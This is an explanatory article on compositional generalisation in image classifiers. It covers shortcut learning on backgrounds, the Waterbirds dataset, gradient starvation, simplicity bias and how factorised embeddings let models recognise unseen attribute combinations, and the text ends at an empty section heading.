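# Why classifiers fail on new combinations of familiar features

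## What does it mean for an input to combine familiar features in an unfamiliar way?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to assign each input one of a fixed set of labels, such as "cow" or "horse". Classifiers tend to do well on inputs that resemble those examples, but they are less reliable when every part of an input is familiar and the combination was rare or absent in training. For example, a model that can recognise cows and beaches may fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Researchers call the ability to classify such inputs correctly compositional generalisation.

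A figure in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows three photographs of cows, each with the five highest-confidence tags from ClarifAI, a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the tags included "cow", "pasture" and "grass", all at 0.99. For a cow on a beach, they were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", none of which names an animal. A third photograph, also by the sea, got "mammal" at 0.96 but not "cow". Three photographs illustrate the problem but are too few to measure how often it happens. The figure also doesn't include the number of beach cows in ClarifAI's training images, so the usual explanation, that there were hardly any, is a plausible guess.

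The 2018 version of ClarifAI is out of date, but newer models have the same difficulty. In *ORIC*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2025) asked four vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present. When the object suited the scene, all four models, including GPT-5, scored 96 or more on F1, a measure that penalises both missed objects and false alarms and has a maximum of 100. The researchers then kept the images and the correct answers but asked about less expected objects, such as a vehicle that was present at a baseball field or a sheep that was absent from a field with a cow in it. Scores fell to about 60, where guessing would give about 50. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the clash between object and scene, since the images were the same. But the objects were different, and some of the drop may have occurred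 because objects such as a vehicle behind a baseball field may be harder to see than a bat.

### Distributions, attributes and groups

The training distribution is the probability distribution from which the training examples are drawn. An input drawn from that distribution is in-distribution, and an input drawn from a different one is out-of-distribution. Distribution shift is any difference between a model's training distribution and the distribution of inputs it receives in use.

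The standard way to classify shifts is by which part of the distribution changes. If x is the input and y is the label, the joint distribution P(x, y) equals both P(y | x)P(x) and P(x | y)P(y), and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) derives three types of shift from these two products. In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) does not, so the pictures differ but the same picture would still get the same label. In label shift, P(y) changes but P(x | y) does not, as when cows become more common but look the same as before. In concept shift, P(y | x) changes but P(x) does not, so the same picture now needs a different label.

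A cow on a beach is an example of covariate shift, because the input is unusual but the correct label is still "cow". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) also counts changes in contrast or brightness as covariate shift, so the term does not distinguish new combinations of familiar parts from other changes to the input. Making that distinction requires a way to describe the parts.

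An attribute is a property of an input, such as animal species or background, that takes one of several values. Researchers also call attributes "factors" or "concepts". A group is the set of all inputs that share one combination of attribute values, for example all pictures of cows on beaches. The support of a distribution is the set of inputs or groups with non-zero probability, so no training example can come from a group outside the training support.

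Attributes describe the input, while a feature is a quantity that the model computes from the input and uses for its prediction. A core feature, such as one that tracks the animal's shape, determines the label in every setting of interest. A spurious feature, such as one that tracks grass, predicts the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on spurious features and succeeds on the training distribution.

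### The Waterbirds dataset

Much of the research on such failures uses Waterbirds, a small artificial dataset in which the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs in an existing collection and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (oceans or natural lakes) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest).

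In the training set 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In the test set each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. With two attributes of two values each there are four groups, for which *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists these counts:

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 2,255 |
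| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 642 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 642 |

A classifier that predicted the label from the background alone would get 4,555 of the 4,795 training images right, or 95%. On the test images, it would get exactly half right and misclassify every waterbird on land.

### Rare groups and missing groups

The original Waterbirds dataset is an example of subpopulation shift, in which every group occurs in training and only the proportions change. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) writes the training distribution as Σ α_g P_g, where P_g is the distribution of examples within group g and α_g is the group's weight. The distribution in use is Σ β_g P_g, with the same P_g but new weights. The weight of waterbirds on land rises from 1.2% in training to 11.1% in the test set.

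Nobody knows the new weights in advance, so Yang and colleagues, following Sagawa and colleagues, look for the classifier that does best under the least favourable weights. The average loss over a mixture is a weighted mean of the losses on its groups, so it can never exceed the loss on the worst group. Guarding against all possible weights therefore means minimising the worst group's loss. This is why papers in the field report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst.

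Compositional shift is a harder case, in which some combinations appear only once the classifier is in use. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) defines it by two conditions. Let z be a combination of attribute values, such as (waterbird, land), p the training distribution and q the test distribution.

- The inputs within each group stay the same: p(x | z) = q(x | z) for every z that one can assemble from attribute values seen in training.
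- The test groups include new combinations of known values: the test support is not contained in the training support, but every value in every test group occurs somewhere in training.

The Waterbirds dataset would meet this definition if we removed the 56 waterbirds on land from the training set and left the test set unchanged. The model would still see waterbirds (on water) and land (behind landbirds) during training, but never together. If we removed all the waterbirds instead, the test set would contain an unknown class, which would violate the requirement that every value be familiar.

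The other requirement is less certain to hold outside the laboratory. Cutting and pasting makes it nearly true by design, since the same kinds of bird appear on both backgrounds. But a real cow on a beach may stand in surf or in the glare off wet sand, and then it differs from other cows in more than its background. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that most of the existing methods it compared lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds when the mix of species in the smallest group changed between training and test. A shift can therefore be compositional in its groups and also bring changes within them.

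Reweighting can increase a rare group's influence on training, but it can't do this for a missing group. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss on the training examples. Mahajan and colleagues point out that the expected loss is a sum over groups, Σ p(z)R(z), where R(z) is the loss on group z. Waterbirds on land enter this sum with a weight of about 0.012. A developer can raise that weight by counting each of the 56 images about 62 times, which would give the group about the same weight as landbirds on land. If the group were missing from the training data, its weight would be zero and there would be no images to reweight.

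A rule that calls a bird a waterbird if it has a waterbird's shape fits all 4,739 images that remain after the deletion. So does a rule that also requires water behind the bird. The training loss therefore doesn't favor either rule, but the second misclassifies every waterbird on land. With the 56 images included, the second rule makes 56 errors in training.

A model that predicts the whole combination, bird and background together, does even worse because, as Mahajan and colleagues note, training with ERM leads it to give an unseen combination a probability of zero. If it recognises the background as land, the only combination left is landbird on land. A model that predicts only the bird can still answer "waterbird" and may get the new group right, depending on which features it has learned. In experiments by Mahajan and colleagues, removing a group from Waterbirds lowered worst-group accuracy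 both for ordinary training and for methods designed for rare groups.

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter definition than Mahajan and colleagues, under which the test set contains only combinations that were missing from training. Mahajan and colleagues also allow familiar combinations in the test set, so a high overall score can include complete failure on the new ones. For example, if training lacks waterbirds on land, these make up 11% of the Waterbirds test images, and a classifier that gets all of them wrong can still reach 89% accuracy.

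### Why some combinations are always missing

When there are only four groups, a few more photographs could fill in a missing one, but covering every combination becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows. If inputs have m attributes and each attribute takes d values, there are d^m combinations. Ten attributes with ten values each give 10^10, or ten billion.

Suppose images vary in ten attributes, each with ten possible values. Ten images could show every value, if the first had value one of every attribute, the second had value two, and so on. But there are ten billion possible combinations, so even a billion images, each with a different combination, would leave nine-tenths of the combinations unseen. An eleventh attribute would add ten values and multiply the number of combinations by ten.

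The count overstates the practical problem a little, because many combinations will never occur in use. But gaps open up long before the numbers become astronomical. NICO++, a photographic dataset in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, has 60 classes and six attribute values, hence 360 groups. Its 62,657 training images would come to 174 per group if they were spread evenly. They are not, and the smallest group has none. (Yang and colleagues still file this under subpopulation shift, which they use as a broader term that takes in attributes missing from training.)

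### New attributes on one object, new objects in one scene

The unfamiliar combination may lie within a single object. Camposampiero and colleagues give the example of a model that has seen yellow apples and green bananas and must then label a green apple. Here every input has a value for each attribute in a fixed list, so the count d^m applies unchanged.

The unfamiliar part may also be which objects share a scene and how they relate. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, study traffic scenes that vary in the number of signals, pedestrians and cars, and in which signal controls which car. The possible scenes therefore can't be listed by combining a fixed set of attributes, and familiar objects can interact in ways that never appeared in the data. In one example, at most one signal controls each car in the training scenes. Two rules fit those scenes equally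 well. Under the first, a car brakes if any of its signals shows "walk", and under the second, it brakes if an odd number of them do. (Under both rules, drivers do the opposite 20% of the time.) If two signals control a car, both show "walk" and nobody is crossing, the probability that the car brakes is 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second. Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that, in general, data from some arrangements of objects do not determine what happens in a new one without further assumptions.

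A cow on a beach falls between these cases. Waterbirds treats the background as another attribute, which works when each picture has one animal and one setting. This works less well for photographs of busier scenes, where it makes sense to consider how unusual an object is in its surroundings as well as whether the pairing is new. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025) does this with photographs edited to contain objects that suit the scene to varying degrees. The surroundings helped vision-language models identify objects that belonged there but interfered with identifying objects that did not.

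Both kinds of new combination differ from a background that is itself new, which Beery and colleagues tested in their main experiment with wildlife cameras at locations absent from training. They also differ from three other well-known sources of error. The first is unknown classes, which are the concern of most research on out-of-distribution detection, according to *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026). The right answer for an unknown class is not among the labels the model has learned, whereas the right answer for a cow on a beach is. The second is image corruption, such as blur or poor contrast, which degrades the picture without changing its content. A photograph of a cow on a beach can be perfectly sharp. The third is adversarial perturbation, a small change to the pixels that an attacker computes to cause an error, whereas an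 unaltered photograph of a cow on a beach can cause one.

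## Why does a classifier learn the background instead of the object?

A classifier trained on photographs of cows on grass can score well by detecting the grass. It may then miss cows elsewhere and detect animals where there are none. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call this shortcut learning. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, they describe a network that labels an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

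Shortcut learning has two causes, one in the training data and one in the learning process. In the data, the background may predict the label better than the object does, in which case the most accurate possible classifier would rely on the background. During learning, networks often come to rely on whichever cue is easier to learn, even when the object would predict the label perfectly.

### When the background is the better guide

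Suppose a classifier must tell cows from camels, which are equally common, and can use two cues. The animal's shape points to the right answer 90% of the time, and the background (grass for cows, sand for camels) does so 95% of the time. Suppose also that the cues are independent given the label, so a misleading background doesn't make a misleading shape any more likely.

By Bayes' rule, the evidence from a cue that is right with probability p is its log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). The best classifier adds the log-odds when the cues agree and follows the cue with the larger log-odds when they conflict. Shape is right 90% of the time, which gives log-odds of 2.20, and the background is right 95% of the time, which gives 2.94, so the classifier follows the background in every conflict. This is the right choice on average, because in 1,000 pictures the background would be right in 95 conflicts and the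 shape in only 45. But the classifier also labels every cow on sand a camel. If the background were right only 85% of the time, its log-odds would be 1.73 and the best classifier would follow the shape.

| Background right | Log-odds of background | Best rule follows | Accuracy overall | Accuracy where background misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | background | 95% | 0% |
| 85% | 1.73 | shape | 90% | 90% |

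Real photographs vary in how clearly they show the animal, so a real classifier would switch gradually from one cue to the other. Backgrounds also contain several cues, whose log-odds add up if they are independent. Two background cues that are each right 80% of the time have log-odds of 1.39 each, and together they outweigh a shape cue that is right 90% of the time.

An experiment in *Gradient Starvation* (2020) comes close to this calculation. The images show handwritten digits in red or green, and the task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a rule based on the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time (log-odds 1.10). Colour matches the label in 90% of the images in one part of the training data and 80% in the other (log-odds 2.20 and 1.39), so the best rule follows the colour in both. In the test images, colour matches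 the label only 10% of the time. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training images and 23.7% on the test images, whereas a network that saw the digits in grey scored 73.0% on the test. On new images where colour matched the label as often as in training, following the colour would beat a perfect reading of the digits by 5 to 15 percentage points.

More data of the same kind doesn't help here, because it contains the same correlation. Photos from a second farm that also keeps 95% of its cows on grass add little to photos from the first. Data in which the correlation varies can help. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies data from several environments, such as different places or cameras. It uses a quantity γ that measures, roughly, how much the average of a spurious feature differs between environments once the core features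 are fixed. If γ is zero, it can be impossible to identify the core features even with unlimited data. In one version of the model, the number of examples needed grows as 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples the data required. The statistical results assume linear relations and normally distributed variables.

Zhou and colleagues also construct cases in which the data contain enough information to identify the core feature. An exhaustive search could find it, but no efficient algorithm could, if a related search problem is as hard as they assume. These are worst cases, and ordinary photographs may be easier.

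The effect of a stronger correlation also appears in object detection, where a model must find objects in a picture as well as name them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, used pictures of buses and trucks. They built four datasets in which the probability that a truck was white ran from 0.75 to 0.9, and adjusted the colours of the buses as well. They then tested the detectors on images with the same colour bias as in training and on the original, unbiased test images. Between the weakest and the strongest bias, accuracy on trucks rose by 4.2% on the biased images. On the unbiased images, mean average precision for trucks, a score that covers both finding and naming, fell by 21%. (The paper does not say whether these are percentage points or relative changes.)

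Some of the rise may come from the tests, since a test set with more white trucks is easier for a detector that uses colour. This can't explain the fall, because the unbiased images stayed the same. But the experiment does not separate the two causes of shortcut learning. A stronger correlation makes colour a better guide, and it may also make colour quicker to learn.

### When the object would predict the label perfectly

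If shape always predicted the correct label, its log-odds would be infinite, and the best classifier would never follow the background over shape. If the background were also always right, as when every cow in the training set stands on grass, the two cues would never conflict, and a classifier could fit the training data equally well with either one. How much it relied on each would then depend on how the network learns.

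Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that had to tell stars from moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It learned location, and its accuracy dropped to chance when stars and moons appeared in other positions. The result depends on the network being fully connected, with separate weights for each position in the image. According to Geirhos and colleagues, a convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere, could not have taken this shortcut.

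Networks tend to settle on simple rules, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. To test it, *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from that feature alone. A feature is simple if a single threshold separates the classes. It is more complex if the classes alternate in bands, so that low values mean one class, higher values the other, and still higher values the first again.

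In one experiment, Shah and colleagues trained four standard architectures on 50,000 images, each a handwritten digit joined to a photograph. One class paired a zero with a car, and the other paired a one with a truck. All four architectures reached 100% accuracy. Shuffling the photographs among the images did not change the networks' outputs, but shuffling the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet one of the architectures reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs to learn from.

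The digit always predicted the correct label and the photograph was slightly less reliable, so a classifier lost no accuracy on such images by ignoring the photograph. The result therefore doesn't show that relying on the digit was a mistake.

In another experiment, the simple feature was right 95% of the time, while each of the complex features, with seven bands, was right every time, so the best rule would have scored 100%. Shah and colleagues trained six fully connected networks, with one or two hidden layers of 100 to 300 units, and these scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on test data. When the researchers shuffled the simple feature, accuracy fell to 50%, so the networks were relying on it alone. When they removed it before training, the same networks learned the banded features from the same number of examples and scored 100%. Tuning the learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay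 didn't solve the problem.

The statistical cause cannot explain this, because the networks relied on an imperfect cue when a perfect one was available. Shah and colleagues also prove a result for a network with one hidden layer whose input contains a simple feature and a three-band feature, both perfectly predictive. Under their assumptions about the starting weights and the training procedure, the weights on the simple feature become larger by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of input coordinates, while the weights on the three-band feature barely change from their starting values.

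*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for real images of textures, such as textiles. The low-frequency components of an image describe gradual changes across it, while the high-frequency ones describe fine detail. The networks learned from a few low-frequency components, even though the fine detail predicted the class better.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) returns to the images of digits and photographs. It ranks a network's features by spectral analysis, treats the top-ranked ones as the most important, and finds that networks generally do respond to the photograph. If so, the networks in the original experiment may have learned something about the photographs that had no visible effect on their predictions, which would be a milder failure than not learning it at all.

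It is also unclear whether networks favour patterns because they are simple. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that networks first learn differences between the class averages, then how pairs of input values vary together, and only later more complex statistics. But it also suggests that networks may instead favour patterns that occur often, and that simple patterns happen to be common, either in nature or because of how people collect data. The experiments by Shah and colleagues don't rule this out, because the threshold on the simple feature works for nearly all the examples, while each band of a complex feature covers only some of them.

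### How the amount of data changes the choice

If networks favour simple rules, how much data does it take to make a more complex rule worth learning? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, answer this by treating a network as a program for compressing the training labels. They assume that training finds the rule with the lowest total cost in bits:

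total cost = L + N × c

Here L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and c is the average number of bits needed to record a label given the rule's prediction. If the rule is always right, c is zero.

Suppose a background rule is right 95% of the time and a shape rule is always right. Encoding each label takes 0.286 bits on average with the background rule and none with the shape rule. If the shape rule itself takes, say, 1,000 more bits to describe, the total description using shape becomes shorter at about 3,500 examples. If the background rule is right 99% of the time, it needs only 0.081 bits per label, and the shape description becomes shorter at about 12,400 examples. A stronger correlation between background and label therefore takes more data to overcome, even if shape predicts the label perfectly.

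More data can also make a classifier rely on the background. Suppose that subtle background details reveal where a photographer took each picture, and that knowing the place improves predictions on the training distribution. A rule that uses these details may be too complex to be worth learning from a small dataset, but worth learning from a large one. Marty and colleagues therefore expect a classifier to learn the core feature only within a certain range of dataset sizes. For the cows and camels there would be no such range, because the background predicts the label correctly more often than the shape does and is presumably easier to describe.

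Marty and colleagues tested the theory on coloured digits with a small watermark at the edge of each image. Colour was the easy cue, and the watermark was a complex one that networks could use only by memorising many patterns. They report that changing the amount of data changed which feature the networks relied on, as the theory predicts. This supports the theory for images whose features the researchers designed, but it is much harder to say how many bits "the shape of a cow" would take in a photograph.

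### Gradient starvation

The compression theory predicts which rule a network ends up learning but does not describe how it learns that rule. One proposed mechanism is gradient starvation, in which a feature the network learns early slows its learning of other features.

Training changes each weight according to the gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in that weight. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, each example's gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. For two classes, p starts at about 50%, so the factor starts at about 0.5. Once the model has learned to use the grass in a picture of a cow, and p has risen to 99%, the factor is 0.01. The cow's shape is as informative as before, but the picture now provides only about a fiftieth as much signal for learning it.

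Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named the phenomenon in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. They took pictures of cats and dogs, brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats, and trained a standard network on them. It scored 100% on test pictures altered the same way but 43.2% on unaltered ones, below the 50% expected from random guessing. The altered training pictures still showed whiskers, ears and outlines, but brightness alone was enough to reduce the loss.

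They also derive a limit for a simple network under strong assumptions. Suppose that one feature occurs in every example of a class and another in only 10% of them, and that neither occurs in the other class, so either feature is enough to identify the class. When the network reaches 99.99% confidence about examples with only the common feature, its confidence about an example with only the rare feature is at most 72%. If the rare feature occurs in 1% of the class's examples, the limit is 52%, barely better than guessing.

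*Gradient Starvation* generalises this idea. It defines feature i as starving feature j if strengthening i in the data reduces the trained model's response to j. Using a linear approximation to a very wide network, the paper proves that this happens for two features of unequal strength that overlap in the same examples. In a demonstration with points on a plane, a slight shift of the data let a straight line just separate the classes. The network then used only the horizontal coordinate, although a curved boundary using both coordinates would have left a wider margin between the classes. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not change this.

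The same paper tests the idea on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell blond hair from dark, and only 0.85% of the training images show blond men. Ordinary training gave 94.6% accuracy on average and 40.4% on the worst group. Adding a penalty on large outputs, designed to counter starvation, lowered the average to 91.6% but raised the worst group to 83.2%. Both methods used the same images, so the data alone did not make the poor result on blond men unavoidable. But the three-point drop in average accuracy suggests that gender was also a useful cue, as in the statistical explanation.

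If the order of learning matters, changing the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates, should change which feature the network relies on. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Muon, a newer optimiser that learns different features at a more even pace. The images contained a digit, which determined the label, and a spurious pixel. While the pixel was faint, SGD did better because it mainly learned the digit. As the pixel grew brighter, SGD mainly learned the pixel instead, and Muon did better. Making a pixel brighter does not make it a more reliable guide to the label, so the change must have come from how easily the network could learn it. The experiment also shows that learning one feature first is harmless, or even useful, if that feature is the one that determines the label.

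Starvation can be complete only if the background never misleads. Suppose five of 100 training images have a misleading background, such as a cow on a beach. The model has so far learned only the background, and it gives 95% probability to the label that usually goes with it. The factor 1 − p, where p is the probability given to the correct label, is then 0.05 for each of the 95 ordinary images and 0.95 for each of the five exceptions. If shape is a perfect cue, the ordinary images together contribute 4.75 to the signal for learning it, and so do the exceptions. The total of 9.5 is about a fifth of what it was at the start (100 × 0.5 = 50), and half of it comes from just five images. Without those five, p could rise towards 100% and the signal would fade to nothing.

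### Memorising the exceptions

Even when the training data includes the exceptions, a large network can fit them without learning the shape, because it has enough parameters to fit each one separately using details that occur in no other image. As the loss on the exceptions falls towards zero, so does the gradient that might have led the network to learn the shape.

The experiments above show signs of this. In the study by Shah and colleagues, the networks that relied on a 95% cue scored between 98.4% and 99.9% on their training data, so they had fitted most of the exceptions in a way that did not carry over to new data. On the coloured digits, the network scored 91.1% in training, although no general rule based on colour and shape could have been right more than 90% of the time.

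In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) used simulations and two image datasets to test models well past the size at which training error reached zero. The larger models made fewer errors on average but could make more on minority groups. Whether they did depended on the relative sizes of the majority and minority groups and on how clear a signal the spurious feature gave.

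Their explanation, worked out for linear models, is that training favours solutions that require memorising fewer examples. Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water, shows how this could favour the background. A model that relies on the background has to memorise 240 exceptions, while one that relies on shape has to memorise the birds whose shape it misreads. If it misread 10% of the 4,795 training images, it would have about 480 to memorise.

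The compression theory of Marty and colleagues leads to a similar trade-off. If a background rule is right 95% of the time, recording the label of each exception takes 4.3 bits. When there are few exceptions, recording all their labels takes fewer bits than describing a complex shape rule.

Sagawa and colleagues found that discarding some of the majority examples solved the problem in large models, but giving the minority examples more weight did not. Memorisation would explain this, because once a model fits an example almost perfectly, its loss on that example is close to zero and remains so even when multiplied by 60.

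### When is it an error to use the context?

The background is often good evidence of what an object is. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) object to dismissing every link between objects and backgrounds as a spurious correlation. One of their examples is a particular dog that is almost impossible to identify without seeing its owners. Another is a spectacled bear whose distinctive facial markings are partly hidden, so the surroundings help identify the species.

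Janouskova and colleagues also cite an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues on part of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One classifier learned from the objects alone and another from the backgrounds alone. The background classifier correctly classified nearly 75% of the images that the object classifier got wrong, so removing the background can discard useful information. In their own experiments, Janouskova and colleagues found that cropping images to the object improved accuracy when the backgrounds were unusual and reduced it when they were ordinary.

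Two of their pictures show that an object's surroundings can help a classifier or mislead it. They tested both on CLIP, a model that matches images with short descriptions. Given only the part of a picture that contained a car, CLIP labeled it "plug" with 46% confidence, but given the whole picture, it chose "car" with 80%. For a picture of an apple, CLIP labeled the cropped version correctly with 99% confidence but labeled the whole picture "tennis ball" with 89%.

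People use context too. Geirhos and colleagues, summarising earlier studies, report that people react faster to objects in their expected surroundings, but that removing the surroundings affects people's answers much less than those of networks. They give no figures for the difference. These findings are weaker evidence of how well people cope with misleading backgrounds, which are a harder test than missing ones because they can suggest a wrong answer.

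Whether using the background is an error depends partly on where the classifier will be used. In the cow and camel example, following the background is better than following the shape as long as the background is right more than 90% of the time. It becomes an error if the classifier is used where the correlation is weaker. Even where the correlation holds, it is an error if cows on sand matter as much as cows on grass, because the classifier will get every cow on sand wrong, however high its average accuracy is.

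How much weight the background should get also depends on the picture. A distant animal in fog might give a shape cue that is right only 60% of the time (log-odds of 0.41), so the classifier should follow a background cue with log-odds of 2.94 instead. In a clear side view, shape might be right 99.9% of the time (6.91), and following the same background cue over shape would be a mistake even by the standards of the training distribution. The apple looks like this kind of mistake, although a model that is 99% confident is not necessarily right 99% of the time.

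## When can a model that knows the parts recognise a new combination of them?

A classifier that relies on water to identify waterbirds will miss a waterbird on land. A classifier that has learned about both birds and backgrounds can also miss it, because learning the parts doesn't determine how the model will represent them together.

Most image classifiers work in two steps. An encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, and a final layer separates the labels with straight boundaries. Embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose a model trains on three of the four groups in Waterbirds and gives them these embeddings:

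| Group | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Landbird on land | (0, 0) |
| Landbird on water | (0, 2) |
| Waterbird on water | (4, 2) |

The boundary with the widest margin between the two kinds of bird is the vertical line x = 2, and the model classifies everything to the right of it as a waterbird. The model has never seen waterbirds on land. It will classify them correctly if their embedding is (4, 0), but as landbirds if it is (1, −1).

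An embedding of (1, −1) still contains the information needed to identify both the bird and the background. The sloping line y = x − 1 separates all waterbirds from all landbirds, and the horizontal line y = 1 separates the backgrounds. Researchers call an attribute decodable if a simple classifier can read it from the embeddings after training on examples of every combination. Both attributes are decodable, but nothing in the three training groups causes the model to tilt its boundary. A developer could correct the error by adding pictures of waterbirds on land, the combination missing from the training set.

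### Linear factorisation

When waterbirds on land are at (4, 0), changing the bird from landbird to waterbird always adds (4, 0) to the embedding, whatever the background. Changing the background from land to water always adds (0, 2), whatever the bird. Each embedding is then the sum of one vector for the bird and one for the background. This property is linear factorisation, and for m attributes with values z₁ to z_m it reads

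embedding = u₁(z₁) + u₂(z₂) + … + u_m(z_m).

With two attributes of two values each, the four embeddings are the corners of a parallelogram, so any three of them determine the fourth. Waterbird on land should be at landbird on land minus landbird on water plus waterbird on water, which is (0, 0) − (0, 2) + (4, 2) = (4, 0). If it is at (1, −1) instead, its position can't be worked out from the other three.

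### More images or more combinations?

A network won't necessarily arrange its embeddings in this way. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh investigated when networks do in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025). They trained networks on images with two labelled attributes, such as digit and colour. Each attribute has n values, which makes n² combinations, and each value appears in training with only k values of the other attribute. With three digits and three colours, for example, if k = 2, they train the network on six of the nine combinations and test it on the other three. Other properties, such as position or orientation, vary freely.

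The main network was a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, with one output for each attribute. Most of the images were artificial: coloured digits, simple drawn shapes, rendered 3D scenes and rendered animals on various backgrounds. For each network, the researchers reported the training checkpoint that scored best on the unseen combinations. Developers can't choose a checkpoint this way in practice, so the results are somewhat optimistic.

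With n = 3 and k = 2, accuracy was close to 100% on the combinations seen in training. On unseen combinations, accuracy in recognising digits fell by around 78 points to about 22%, which is worse than the 33% expected from guessing. The design may explain this. Each colour is missing one digit in training, so a network can learn never to answer with that digit for that colour, even though it is always the right answer in the test.

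In every dataset, at least one attribute lost only between 3% and 17%, while others in the same images lost far more. This is consistent with shortcut learning.

Uselis and colleagues then increased the number of training images without adding combinations, from 7,500 to 30,000 on two of the datasets and up to 120,000 on two others. Accuracy on unseen combinations remained 60% to 80% lower than on seen ones. But this test used k = 1, so each digit appeared in only one colour. If every 0 is red, the images don't show whether "0" refers to the shape or the colour, however many there are. A fairer test used k = 2 on MPI3D, a collection of photographs of objects in a controlled scene, and more images did not help there either.

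Training on more combinations did improve accuracy on unseen ones. In one comparison, the network trained on 60,000 images of coloured digits, with ten digits and ten colours giving 100 possible combinations. It scored 66.0% on unseen combinations when the training images covered 40 combinations, and 95.1% when the same number of images covered 80, even though each combination then had half as many images. The test sets also differed, with 60 unseen combinations in the first case and 20 in the second. A vision transformer, a different kind of network, went from 71.0% to 94.5%.

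Adding values to the attributes also improved accuracy on new combinations, even when k stayed fixed and the network therefore saw a smaller share of the combinations. A network that sees each colour with two of ten digits apparently learns more about colour in general than one that sees each colour with two of three.

But high coverage was not always enough. On a set of abstract shapes in 14 colours, the network was trained on each shape in 13 of the 14 colours and scored only 80.1% on the missing combinations.

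### From decodable to factorised

Uselis and colleagues studied what changes inside a network when it is trained on more combinations. They measured how well a simple classifier could decode each attribute, how closely the embeddings fitted a sum of one vector per attribute, and how well the network did on unseen combinations. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in the embeddings that the sum explains, which is 1 for a perfect fit. The results fell into three phases, which depend on how many combinations the training data covers, not on how long training lasts.

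| Combinations seen in training | Accuracy when decoding attributes | Linear factorisation | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 10% | under 80% | little | about chance |
| About 25% to 75% | 100% | partial | 60% to 80% |
| Above about 75% | 100% | strong (R² above 0.8) | above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle row, the networks' embeddings contain every attribute, but their classifiers still fail on a fifth or more of the new combinations. This is the case where waterbirds on land sit at (1, −1). The experiment doesn't prove that factorisation caused the better results in the last row, since the extra combinations could have improved the factorisation and the results independently. But the geometry gives a reason to expect a causal link.

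The reason is that, if the embeddings factorise perfectly, very few combinations are enough. Suppose a model sees the digit 0 in red and green, 1 in green and blue, and 2 in blue and red. It has never seen a blue 0, but it can work out the embedding from the average embeddings of three groups that it has seen:

blue 0 = green 0 − green 1 + blue 1.

The vectors for "green" and "1" cancel, leaving the sum of the vectors for "0" and "blue". Uselis and colleagues prove that the same method works for any number of values if the combinations follow this circular pattern, so two combinations per value are enough. With ten digits and ten colours, 20 combinations determine the other 80.

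The proof's assumptions help explain why the networks needed most of the combinations when 20 out of 100 should be enough. The proof starts from an encoder that already factorises perfectly, whereas the networks had to learn their encoders from the same incomplete data. It also requires the vectors for different values to point in sufficiently independent directions. According to the paper, this is impossible if there are too many values for the size of the embedding, but a weaker condition would probably be enough.

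### Do pretrained models factorise?

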